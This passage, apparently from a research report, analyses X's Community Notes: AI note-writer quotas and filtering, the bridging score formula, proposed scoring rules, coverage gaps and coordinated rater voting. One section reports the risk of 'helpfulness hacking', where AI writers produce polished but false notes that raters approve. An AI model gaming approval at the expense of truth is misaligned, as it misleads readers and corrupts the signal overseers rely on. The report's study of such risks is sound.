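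The Small feed contained only 24.3 percent of the posts on which a human-written note became visible, while the XXL feed contained 73.4 percent of them but also many posts that needed no note.

The daily quota depends on the hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all counted notes

If a writer has 100 counted notes, of which raters found 18 helpful and 3 not helpful and left 79 undecided, its hit rate is (18 − 3) / 100, or 15 percent, which allows 200 notes a day. A hit rate of 5 percent would allow 15 notes, 10 percent 50, and 20 percent or more the maximum of 500. If one of the undecided notes were rated not helpful, the writer's hit rate would fall to 14 percent and its quota to 170.

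X calculates a writer's hit rate over its last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. Suppose the same writer had also produced 100 notes in that fortnight that hardly anyone rated. Its quota would stay at 200 because those notes are left out; if they counted, its hit rate would be 7.5 percent and its quota 32.

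Other rules limit sudden changes. A new writer can submit up to 10 notes a day, and no quota can exceed five times the writer's recent daily average or five notes, whichever is higher. If raters reject three of a writer's last five decided notes, the quota drops to five a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two.

This standard is demanding compared with how human writers perform. Counted in roughly the same way, 10.4 percent of human-written notes are rated helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful, and subtracting the second from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4 percent. The AI formula would limit the average human writer to five notes a day, the minimum allowance.

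Newcomers limited to the Small feed also receive posts late, which makes it harder for them to earn the record needed for access to the larger feeds. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months and received posts only after enough users had flagged them. Where their software and a person both wrote notes on the same post, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X's scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Leaving barely rated notes out of the 14-day rate reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it.

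### Inside the Community Writer

The interface does not check a draft's facts before raters see it. Any further screening is up to whoever runs the AI writer. X's own writer, the Community Writer, is the easiest to examine because X has published its code.

Screening begins by discarding posts that are unlikely to end up with a helpful note. A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, predicts this from the post's text, its views and likes, and its author's followers and history of notes. It drops posts that few people will see, since a note on one is unlikely to collect the ten or so ratings it needs. X switches the model off for the Small feed because users have already sorted those posts.

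Two language models then research the post separately. Grok 4.20 is a general model that works from detailed instructions. CN Grok is a version that X trained further on Community Notes data so that it writes notes people are likely to find helpful. Its prompt also includes sources that users suggested when they asked for a note. Both models can search X and the web, and view images and video. Each writes up to three drafts, and the Community Writer uses ClaimOpinion to pick each model's best draft.

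The drafts then go through three filters, which X calls rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised Grok model, which predicts whether raters will approve the note. Its threshold is looser where more users have asked for a note.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures, and rejects it only if it repeats an identifiable mistake.
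- The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with pictures or video. It compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a video is old, the source has to show exactly the same video.

If the Screenshot Rejector rejects a note, the software runs it three more times and keeps the note only if it passes all three. In an invented example, a single run passes 80 percent of well-sourced notes and 20 percent of badly sourced ones. Retrying raises the pass rate for well-sourced notes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8³, about 90 percent, and for badly sourced notes only to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³, about 21 percent. This looks very worthwhile if each run makes its mistakes independently, but a model that misreads a screenshot once may well misread it again.

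If drafts from both models pass screening, the CN Grok note goes to raters, and in a random 10% of cases the Grok 4.20 note may also go to them. Additional software can revise or delete notes after submission.

### Four weeks in the largest feed

Between 2 and 29 June the XXL feed produced these results:

| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed | 682,889 | |
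| Passed the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Had a draft note | 76,787 | 65.8% |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Gained a helpful note | 946 | 10.5% |

Raters saw a Community Writer note on about one post in 76, and the public saw a note on about one in 720. The software made nearly all the decisions to leave a post without a note.

The first filter usefully removed 83 percent of the posts, but these included about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which a human-written note became visible. The rejectors then stopped every draft on 67,806 posts. They are stricter here than in the Small feed, where 28.4 percent of posts with drafts went on to raters, so both feeds have the same 10.5 percent success rate.

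Notes on 8,035 posts did not succeed, but many of them probably failed because too few people rated them, not because they were bad. Across Community Notes, 54 percent of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings.

### Approval is not truth

Most of these filters estimate whether raters will approve of a note. ClaimOpinion, the Notable Post Model and the Helpfulness Rejector were trained on raters' past verdicts, and the Recent Context Rejector looks for patterns in those verdicts. The quota depends directly on the verdicts, so a false note that raters like raises its writer's quota as much as a true one.

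Like Meta's moderation models, these filters are likely to repeat the consistent mistakes of the people they learned from. If raters seldom open the source and so miss that it doesn't match the note, using several filters before a vote may be hardly safer than the vote alone.

Li and colleagues warned of polished but false notes, a danger they called "helpfulness hacking." They thought it could grow as models get better at assembling impressive evidence for almost any claim. Three of them, Miller, Baxter and Coleman, later presented an AI note writer trained on what people had found helpful. They evaluated it on helpful status, views, speed and the use of raters' time, but not on whether its notes were accurate.

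Predicting whether raters will approve a note is still useful because accuracy is only part of what makes a correction worth showing. When raters marked AI notes as not helpful, their most common reason, given in 50.6 percent of cases, was that the post needed no note. Raters gave this reason 277,282 times in about seven months, which the R Street Institute estimates took 6,900 hours of volunteer work. The institute describes one note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. A filter that checked only accuracy would have let that note through.

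Raters also could not keep up if every draft reached them. Across all its feeds, the Community Writer had drafts for about 240,000 posts in those four weeks and submitted notes on about 40,000. Ten ratings for every post with a draft would require 2.4 million ratings. The R Street Institute's data set held 35.5 million ratings from nearly seven months, or about five million a month, so one writer's drafts would have used almost half of the ratings volunteers supply in a month. X has to discard most drafts, and raters' past verdicts are the largest body of evidence it has for choosing which to keep.

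But training on raters' verdicts can also lead the software to avoid subjects on which raters rarely agree. DiResta, who runs an independent AI note writer, describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and the police all disputed it, and people and AI note writers proposed corrections, but none won enough agreement to appear. A model trained to predict which posts will gain a helpful note may therefore give the next such post a low score. If it does, nobody drafts a correction for raters to approve.

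The quota adds to that pressure. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes an AI note writer that covers only US politics. Mahadevan expects its helpfulness rating to be low for that reason. Under X's rules, a writer that takes on political posts is likely to get a smaller quota than one that covers only mislabelled videos.

### Checking the source

Checking a note against its source provides evidence that does not come from raters. X's admission test does very little of this, because a link passes if the page loads, regardless of its content. The Screenshot Rejector does much more checking, but it is part of the Community Writer and covers only posts with media, and X does not require it of other writers.

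Some independent developers use stricter checks. Nathan Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes a writer that opens the page it wants to cite, extracts the text and checks that it supports the note. Young added this step because language models often invent links. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes and checks the note, so it could misread a page the same way twice. Mahadevan's software has a simpler safeguard against invented links. It may cite only addresses returned by a search, and it drops any note containing an address the model generated itself.

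Both methods work only if software can open the source. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so an AI note writer may have to wait until a journalist repeats what an election official has already published. If such a site also blocks X's link test, the test would count a correct official link as broken.

X could reasonably add a fourth admission test that checks whether a note's sources support what it says. A model would have to judge this and would make mistakes, but those mistakes would be less closely tied to raters' tastes than the mistakes of the existing filters.

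### X as referee and player

X writes the admission tests, fills the feeds, sets the quotas and maintains the scoring code. It also runs the largest AI note writer, which outsiders did not know for most of the first year. In May Indicator described the people behind the leading AI accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In June the R Street Institute wrote that it could not determine who ran them, but it also attributed the most productive ones to small operators, often individuals, and based a policy recommendation on that. X's role became clear in the autumn, when its engineers published their paper and code, as DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* with Alexios Mantzarlis. Raters see a label saying that AI wrote a note, but the label evidently did not help people work out whose AI it was.

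Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer gets no special treatment. It runs outside the company's internal infrastructure, uses only the public interface, and faces the same admission tests, quotas and scoring as every other writer. Anyone can read its code, which lists the accounts it has used.

That guards against one kind of abuse, since a secret exemption would contradict a public and partly checkable statement, but it doesn't put competitors on an equal footing. DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to posts on X, which are among the sources that notes cite most, while X's engineers get both free. X also prohibits developers from using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, but X itself trained CN Grok, a Grok model, on Community Notes data.

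Neutral rules can still favour a writer that is already ahead. In June, AI writers other than the Community Writer wrote 95 percent of their notes on posts from the two smallest feeds, where posts arrive late. When the Community Writer and another AI writer both had an undeleted note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 95 percent of the time. Better notes do not seem to explain its dominance. DiResta calculates that raters find about 9 percent of its notes helpful once deleted notes are included, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not control for cost or for which feeds a writer uses.

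X can change a threshold and benefit from the change without outside approval, though none of this is evidence that it tuned the rules to suit its own software. The choice of posts deserves the closest scrutiny, because raters who can vote down a slanted note have no vote on a post that the software has passed over. People can still write a note on any post, and Miller and colleagues found that 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note in June had no note proposed by an AI.

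## How raters' votes decide which notes are shown

X's scoring program uses raters' votes to determine whether a note is shown. Researchers call it a bridging algorithm because it looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the program's designers at Twitter, sets out the formula that is still the core of the system.

### From majority vote to bridging

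The first version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable. Under that rule, if 90 of a note's 100 raters shared its political leaning, the note could pass even if the other ten all rejected it.

The program has no information about raters' politics, so it uses their past ratings to estimate who tends to disagree with whom. It places people who judged the same notes alike close together on a scale, and people who judged them differently far apart. Nobody labels the ends of the scale, but research cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that it lined up with left and right in a comparison across 13 countries.

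Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a survey in December 2021. Some Twitter users saw misleading posts with a note and others saw the posts alone. Notes chosen by the old rule made people 22 percent less likely to agree with a post, and notes chosen by bridging made them 41 percent less likely. Under bridging, Republicans' helpfulness ratings of the notes rose by about ten percentage points and Democrats' by about three. Twitter also used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the 41 percent figure may overstate the effect. In April 2022, with new notes, the reduction was about 26 percent.

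### The formula

The program counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. A rater's generosity is how far that rater departs from the mean; some people, for example, approve of almost everything. Raters and notes also have viewpoints, which can be positive or negative. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. If a note's viewpoint is zero, raters' viewpoints don't affect its predicted rating.

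The program starts with only the ratings and has to estimate everything else. It looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + penalties on large values

The program penalizes helpfulness, generosity and the mean with a weight of 0.15, five times the weight of 0.03 it applies to viewpoints. When a shared viewpoint and real helpfulness could both explain a set of favourable votes, the program therefore attributes them mostly to the viewpoint. A note earns a high helpfulness score only from approval that viewpoints can't explain. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

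An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, every rater has average generosity, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Three notes get 20 ratings each. With the raters' values held fixed and the penalties at their current strength, the scores come out as follows:

| Raters | "Helpful" votes | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at +1 | 20 of 20 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
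| 10 at +1, 10 at −1 | 20 of 20 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 10 at +1, 10 at −1 | 10 of 20, all from the +1 side | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The top two notes have identical votes, so a majority rule would treat them the same. But the program can attribute the top note's support to viewpoint, because people at +1 like notes at +1. It can't explain the middle note's support this way, because a viewpoint that appealed to one half of that note's raters would put off the other half.

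A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 to earn helpful status from this core model. Only the middle note meets both conditions. It must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings.

The core model is no longer the only way for a note to be published. X has added models for particular topics and groups of users, and since late 2025 a "Gaussian scorer" that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) rebuilt the core model from X's public data and found that 59.2 percent of the notes X had recently published met both of the model's main conditions. The rebuilt model only approximates X's own, but a large minority of visible notes were probably published another way.

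### Why well-liked notes wait

The penalty on helpfulness also makes the number of votes matter. Laprevotte shows that, in the core model,

note's helpfulness = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint product. The 8.97 acts as if every note started with about nine extra ratings with a remainder of zero.

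Take a note whose leftover ratings average 0.6. After 10 ratings it scores 0.6 × 10 / 18.97, or 0.32, and falls short. After 20 it scores 0.6 × 20 / 28.97, or 0.41, and passes. Its raters haven't changed their opinion in the meantime. The note first passes at 18 ratings, and a less popular note needs many more:

| Average leftover rating | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
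| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | Never |

This protects readers from notes that happened to please their first few raters, and makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown. But many notes never get the votes they need. Laprevotte found 529,847 undecided notes that met all the core conditions in the rebuilt model except the helpfulness score. About a third of them, 178,783, would eventually pass if later raters voted the same way as earlier ones. Among those old enough for their full history to be known, 44.3 percent received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8 percent received none after the third.

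A shortage of raters affects small language communities most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes with at least five ratings. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, while the typical note overall had 37. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7 percent, so most of the gap comes from having too few raters. Of the ten languages they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment.

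### When a supporting vote lowers the score

An additional "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. Suppose the note in the example has 18 ratings with an average leftover of 0.6 and a score just above 0.40. If a nineteenth person rates it "helpful" but that vote's leftover is only 0.3, the score falls to 0.397 and the note no longer passes.

This can happen if the nineteenth rater is very generous. If the overall mean is 0.3 and the rater's generosity is 0.4, the program subtracts their sum, 0.7, from the "helpful" rating of 1, leaving 0.3. It can also happen if the rater has average generosity but shares the note's viewpoint. If the rater's viewpoint is 1 and the note's is 0.4, the program again subtracts 0.7. In both cases, the formula had predicted a rating of 1.1, above the maximum of 1.

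The program recalculates its estimates every hour, and a vote from a like-minded rater can then further lower its estimate of the note's helpfulness. Because viewpoints carry the lighter penalty, the program may attribute more of the note's support to viewpoint and less to helpfulness.

Giving such votes little weight makes sense, since they are weak evidence of whether a note appeals to both sides. Counting them against the note is much harder to justify, because a rater who clicks "helpful" surely doesn't expect to help take the note down.

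### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule under which a supporting vote can never reduce a note's chance of being shown. The rule keeps X's estimates of the raters, but instead of using the helpfulness score, it compares the votes on a new note with those on notes X has already published.

The rule records four things for each of the two sides of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far out on that side. It adjusts support and opposition for each rater's generosity and caps them, so that no single vote counts for too much. A note is "at least as strong" as another if it has at least as much support, at least as many ratings of both kinds and no more opposition, on both sides. The rule publishes a note if:

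- it is at least as strong as five notes that X published earlier;
- no note that raters rejected earlier is at least as strong as it;
- its total support reaches a minimum worth about eight typical ratings;
- all of this would still hold after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

A supporting vote increases a note's support and its number of ratings without changing its opposition, so it can't stop the note from being shown. The published notes used as precedents can be about a different subject from the new note. Five published notes about crypto scams could justify showing one about vaccines, because the rule compares only how broadly and strongly raters supported each note.

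Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public records in order. Notes written before 10 November 2025 served as precedents, and the test covered 857,256 notes written between then and 30 August 2026.

| | Notes |
|---|---|
| Published by X | 91,670 |
| Published by the precedent rule | 105,019 |
| Published by both | 69,074 |
| Published only by X | 22,596 |
| Published only by the precedent rule | 35,945 |

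The rule therefore identified 75.4 percent of the notes that X rated helpful. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier, even after allowing for X's processing delays. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X took a very long time on some notes. X would publish 39.2 percent more notes if it ran the rule alongside its present system.

Laprevotte judged the extra notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, who are less likely than ordinary raters to have sought out the topic. These raters found the extra notes helpful 85.8 percent of the time and the notes that only X published helpful 86.5 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They found notes that both systems published helpful 92.0 percent of the time. These ratings are opinions about helpfulness and don't establish whether the notes were true.

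More fundamentally, an offline replay can't show how publishing a note changes who sees it and how they rate it, because it relies on records of what happened without publication. Some of the rule's speed also seems to come from deciding too soon. Of the additions that the rule admitted before X's two-week deadline for status changes, 34.1 percent no longer qualified on the evidence available at the deadline. If X kept rechecking the additions until then, 22,351 would remain, and random raters found those helpful 91.0 percent of the time.

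X may also be able to get a similar gain more simply. When Laprevotte loosened a copy of the Gaussian scorer, the notes that only it added were rated slightly higher than those that only the precedent rule added. Lowering the core model's 0.40 threshold produced worse additions than the precedent rule did. The precedent rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published, though harder for them to suppress one. The rule seems promising for notes that are short of votes, but X would need a live trial to find out how much of the gain remains in practice.

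### More than one kind of disagreement

The formula places every rater on a single line, but people disagree in more than one way. Two conservatives may be close together on that line and still differ sharply over whether to believe a public health agency. If both approve of a note, they have bridged a real disagreement, but the program counts their votes as agreement between similar raters.

Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension in 2022 and found that it added little with the few ratings they had. They expected to add more dimensions as the number of contributors grew. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test on far more data. In their main comparison, a second dimension reduced the error in predicting withheld ratings by 6.0 percent, and a third reduced it by only 0.3 percent more. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine have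 the most extreme positions on it. When they estimated raters' positions without any COVID or Ukraine notes, the second dimension still helped predict how those raters would judge notes on both subjects. This is good evidence of a second kind of disagreement, though calling it "institutional trust" is still an interpretation.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes that divided raters least on the second line and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

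The single line does not explain the whole gap. These divisive notes also had low helpfulness scores in the two-line version, so X's current rule would still leave them unpublished, and some may be worse notes. If X added a second line, it would have to choose between requiring agreement across both lines, which would mean fewer published notes, and accepting agreement across either, which would mean more.

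### What stays uncorrected

Only about 9 percent of the notes proposed on X become visible, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Earlier studies found that roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement had already taken place by the time its note appeared. Meta has reported publishing 6 percent of proposed notes. Miller and colleagues credit AI note writers with supporting 86.0 percent growth in visible notes on X. But how easily a note wins agreement depends heavily on the subject:

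| Topic | Share of notes that X published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

These figures, from Andreou and Sirivianos, cover notes with at least five ratings up to June 2026. The researchers sorted the notes by topic using mostly English keywords, which matched only about a fifth of the notes. Among those matched, a note on a scam was almost four times as likely to be shown as one on an election.

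This deadlock can block dozens of accurate notes, as it did when a false story spread about the Los Angeles mayoral election. Posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, the Associated Press feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, who gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million combined views. None of the notes appeared, though 51 of them correctly refuted the claim.

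Most of these notes had plenty of ratings. A university dashboard that separates notes with too few votes from notes that split raters put nearly all of them in the split group. The precedent rule probably would not have gotten them shown either, since heavy opposition from one side also counts against a note under that rule. DiResta argues that when one political camp is determined to believe a claim, its disagreement is enough to block a basic factual correction.

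Two outside studies suggest that gaps like this are common. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites' credibility, collected false claims on X about the US midterms of November 2026. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that 93.1 percent carried no note and only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. Elon Musk, X's owner, had spread at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts spreading them had a note. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74 percent, according to Fortune (2024). The two groups chose their posts separately, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't prove that coverage got worse.

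Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Corrective notes appeared on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts and 20.5 percent of the X posts. Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labelled under its US fact-checking programme, and that its system is still young.

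Both claims can be true, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. For Indicator, Mantzarlis later collected 6,519 notes Meta had published in the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many of the 6,519 gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. The number of notes per day is therefore a poor measure of how many false claims get corrected.

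None of these coverage studies shows why a note was missing. Perhaps nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or raters were split. More AI writers could help with the first problem and a rule like Laprevotte's with the second, but bridging requires agreement between raters who usually disagree, so it is designed to withhold notes that split them.

Readers can't see why a note is missing either, and they may take its absence as a sign that the post is accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes have the same effect, each note shown makes false posts whose own notes are deadlocked slightly more believable, and so more damaging.

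### Consent without an override

The people who run Community Notes argue that its strict standard gives it authority. After the 2024 study, Keith Coleman, who leads the programme at X, said that a "high bar" keeps notes effective and trusted "across perspectives", according to Digital Rights Monitor. Li and colleagues, who include Coleman, extend the argument to AI. They argue that people's trust in a note depends much more on who evaluates it than on who or what drafted it. A correction approved by people on your own side is harder to dismiss than one from a company's software, which is easily taken as the company's opinion.

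Baxter, an engineer on the programme, also argues that bridging makes notes more accurate, because every note on a divisive subject is rated by someone inclined to reject it, who will check it "from every angle possible" before calling it helpful. This is plausible, and it gives bridging an advantage over a panel of like-minded reviewers. But it depends on hostile raters opening the sources when they could simply vote no, and it doesn't help when they refuse to approve a true note.

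The defence also requires that nobody can overrule the raters. X states that notes do not represent its viewpoint and "cannot be edited or modified by our teams". Meta's *Community Notes* similarly says that contributors decide what to write and how to rate it. Both promises have limits, because notes must follow each platform's general rules. Meta says it will remove notes that break them, and X lets anyone report notes that do. Meta's Oversight Board considers notes an inadequate replacement for fact-checking.

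Because nobody can override the raters' votes, an owner or a government can't order a platform to withdraw an embarrassing note. That protection is valuable on a network whose owner spreads election claims himself. But the lack of an override also meant that nobody could publish the Los Angeles correction, even after a federal prosecutor appointed by Trump's administration had reviewed the official records and called the claim false. An editor with the power to step in would have settled that case in minutes, but would also have given half the audience a reason to distrust later notes.

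The promise covers individual notes and not the formula, whose threshold, penalties and number of viewpoint lines X's staff can still change.

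## How volunteer raters are vetted and coordinated voting is resisted

The scoring formula depends on raters' votes, but X checks little about raters before admitting them. It later ignores the votes of those with a poor record.

### Joining and earning the right to write

X requires contributors to have been active on the platform for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record under its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Meta's requirements are similar, but it accepts two-factor authentication instead of a phone number and requires contributors to be over 18.

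Newcomers can rate notes but not write them. Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* describes a 2022 rule under which everyone starts with a Rating Impact score of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. The score rises when a contributor's ratings match the verdicts that notes eventually receive. Contributors whose own notes are repeatedly judged "not helpful" lose points and can temporarily lose the right to write. The company later extended the requirement to existing contributors because it had "increased average note quality so much", as quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

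### When votes stop counting

A separate score determines whether someone's ratings count. X's program scores notes in two rounds, and the second round leaves out raters whose record is too weak. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from September 2024, defines that record as:

rater's score = (matching ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

A rating is matching if it agrees with the note's final verdict. It is valid if it was made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict, and the note eventually gets a verdict. X publishes ratings after 48 hours, so without these limits people could improve their record by copying known results.

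The cut-off is 0.66. A rater with 21 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.70 and passes. If one of that person's ratings marked as helpful a note that other raters overwhelmingly consider abusive, the score falls to (21 − 10) / 30, or 0.37, and the rater needs 26 matches in a row to pass again. Raters also need at least ten ratings in total, one of them valid. Those who write notes must average at least five helpful notes for every one that raters reject.

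In the second round, X counts a rater's votes either fully or not at all. Most ratings don't affect a rater's score, because most notes never get a verdict. Someone who rates only notes on deadlocked subjects, such as disputed election claims, may never make a valid rating, and X then leaves that person's votes out of the second round.

### What X and the public can see

The entry rules make it harder to create many accounts, but they don't show whether two accounts belong to independent people or whether a person or a program is casting the votes.

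Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) displays a record from X's public data in which a rater, identified only by a long code, marked a note "helpful" at 20:40:43 UTC on 31 December 2024 and gave clarity as a reason. Outsiders can use such codes to follow one rater's votes across many notes and find suspicious patterns, but they can't establish who is behind them. As of late 2025, they couldn't look for such patterns at Meta or TikTok, because neither company gave researchers access to its data.

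### A few people cast most of the votes

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, examined 184 million ratings that about 1.3 million people made up to December 2025. A fifth of the raters cast about 80 percent of the ratings.

The researchers used a smaller set of notes, on posts by accounts with a known party leaning, to estimate each rater's politics from which side's posts the rater tended to defend. The most active tenth of raters split into two camps more sharply than less active raters did, and tilted towards the Republican side. Raters also kept returning to the same people's posts. The number of different authors whose posts they dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if they had chosen at random.

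Nudo and colleagues then reran X's scoring code without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 notes with helpful status (3 percent) lost it. That is a lot of influence for ten people, but it doesn't show that they slanted the results. The core model marks down notes with fewer ratings, so some would have lost that status no matter whose ratings were removed. The paper doesn't report a test that removes the same number of ratings at random, which would show how much of the effect comes from these raters' opinions and how much from the number of ratings they submitted.

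Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much one person can rate, or giving very active raters less weight. Either would worsen the shortage of ratings.

### Coordinated voting

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated raters with known intentions, because nobody can read real raters' intentions from their votes. The simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread among them as unevenly as on X. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness, ran X's code on the ratings and counted the code's mistakes.

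Even when all the raters were honest, the program typically failed to publish around 40 percent or more of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3 percent, which suggests that sparse voting causes much of the loss.

The researchers then had some raters vote against helpful notes that leaned towards one side. The program began to publish fewer of the targeted notes when about 5 percent of raters took part, and at about 20 percent it published none. Notes on the other side were largely unaffected. Fewer hostile raters were needed when the honest ones were polarised or chose to rate notes mainly from one side. In the worst combination of these conditions, 5 percent were enough to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

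X's filter on unreliable raters is supposed to prevent this. It worked while hostile raters were rare. But in a related test, where hostile raters voted against helpful notes of every kind, the filter failed once they made up about 12 percent of the population. The filter compares raters with the consensus, and by then the hostile raters had shifted the consensus so much that they no longer stood out.

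On X, 5 percent of all raters would be about 65,000 people, but few people rate any single note, so a much smaller group could make up a large share of its voters. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a group of five accounts that worked on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts during the 2024 UK election. The group voted against 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Notes on the posts lost their visible status more often than usual.

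Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and it acknowledges that some of their objections were right. The identical wording is good evidence that the five accounts worked together, but the evidence that they got the notes removed is weaker, since ordinary Conservative supporters may have voted the same way.

A sudden fall in published notes on one side could warn of coordinated voting. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that the program published fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent. But Truong and colleagues point out that detecting such a fall requires knowing which notes belong to the targeted side, and the program's own estimates can be inaccurate. They conclude that labels identifying each note's side would have to come from outside the system.

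### Giving better raters more weight

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a finer adjustment than keeping or dropping raters. They add one number per rater to the scoring formula, a "quality sensitivity" that multiplies the note's helpfulness:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + (rater's sensitivity × note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

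If everyone's sensitivity is 1, this is X's core formula. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the leftover part of each rating, after the other terms are subtracted, follows the notes' helpfulness scores:

rater's sensitivity = (sum of leftover × helpfulness + c) / (sum of helpfulness² + c)

The minimum is zero. The constant c, which is about 2.2 with the researchers' data and settings, keeps new raters' sensitivity close to 1 until there is evidence about them. Suppose a rater votes on notes that score either 0.5 or −0.5, and the leftovers are unrelated to those scores, so the first sum is zero. After four notes the rater's sensitivity is 2.2 / (1 + 2.2), or 0.69. After 40 it is 2.2 / (10 + 2.2), or 0.18. When the program next scores a note, it multiplies each leftover by the rater's sensitivity, so this person's vote has much less effect.

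Rewarding raters for consistency alone would be a mistake, because strict partisans are very consistent. In this model, the viewpoint product accounts for a partisan's predictable votes, and only the part of their voting that it doesn't explain can give them weight.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings that 412,381 people made in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The changes in weight were mild. The typical rater's weight stayed at about 1, the lowest 1 percent had weights of 0.48 or less, and the highest 1 percent had weights of 1.45 or more. To test whether sensitivity is a lasting trait, the researchers split each rater's votes into two random halves and estimated it from each. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50, so the method's estimates are much less reliable for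 newcomers.

On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the model needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than the equal-weight formula to be equally accurate. Accuracy here means closeness to the model's own later estimate, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also do well. The researchers therefore added a test on synthetic data with known answers, in which the model's error was 37 percent lower when half of the raters ignored quality. That test somewhat favours the model because the bad raters' behaviour matched its assumptions.

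They also planted 100 groups of like-minded raters in the real data, each voting against well-rated notes from the other side:

| Raters per group | Shift in targeted notes' scores, equal weights | Shift with sensitivity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
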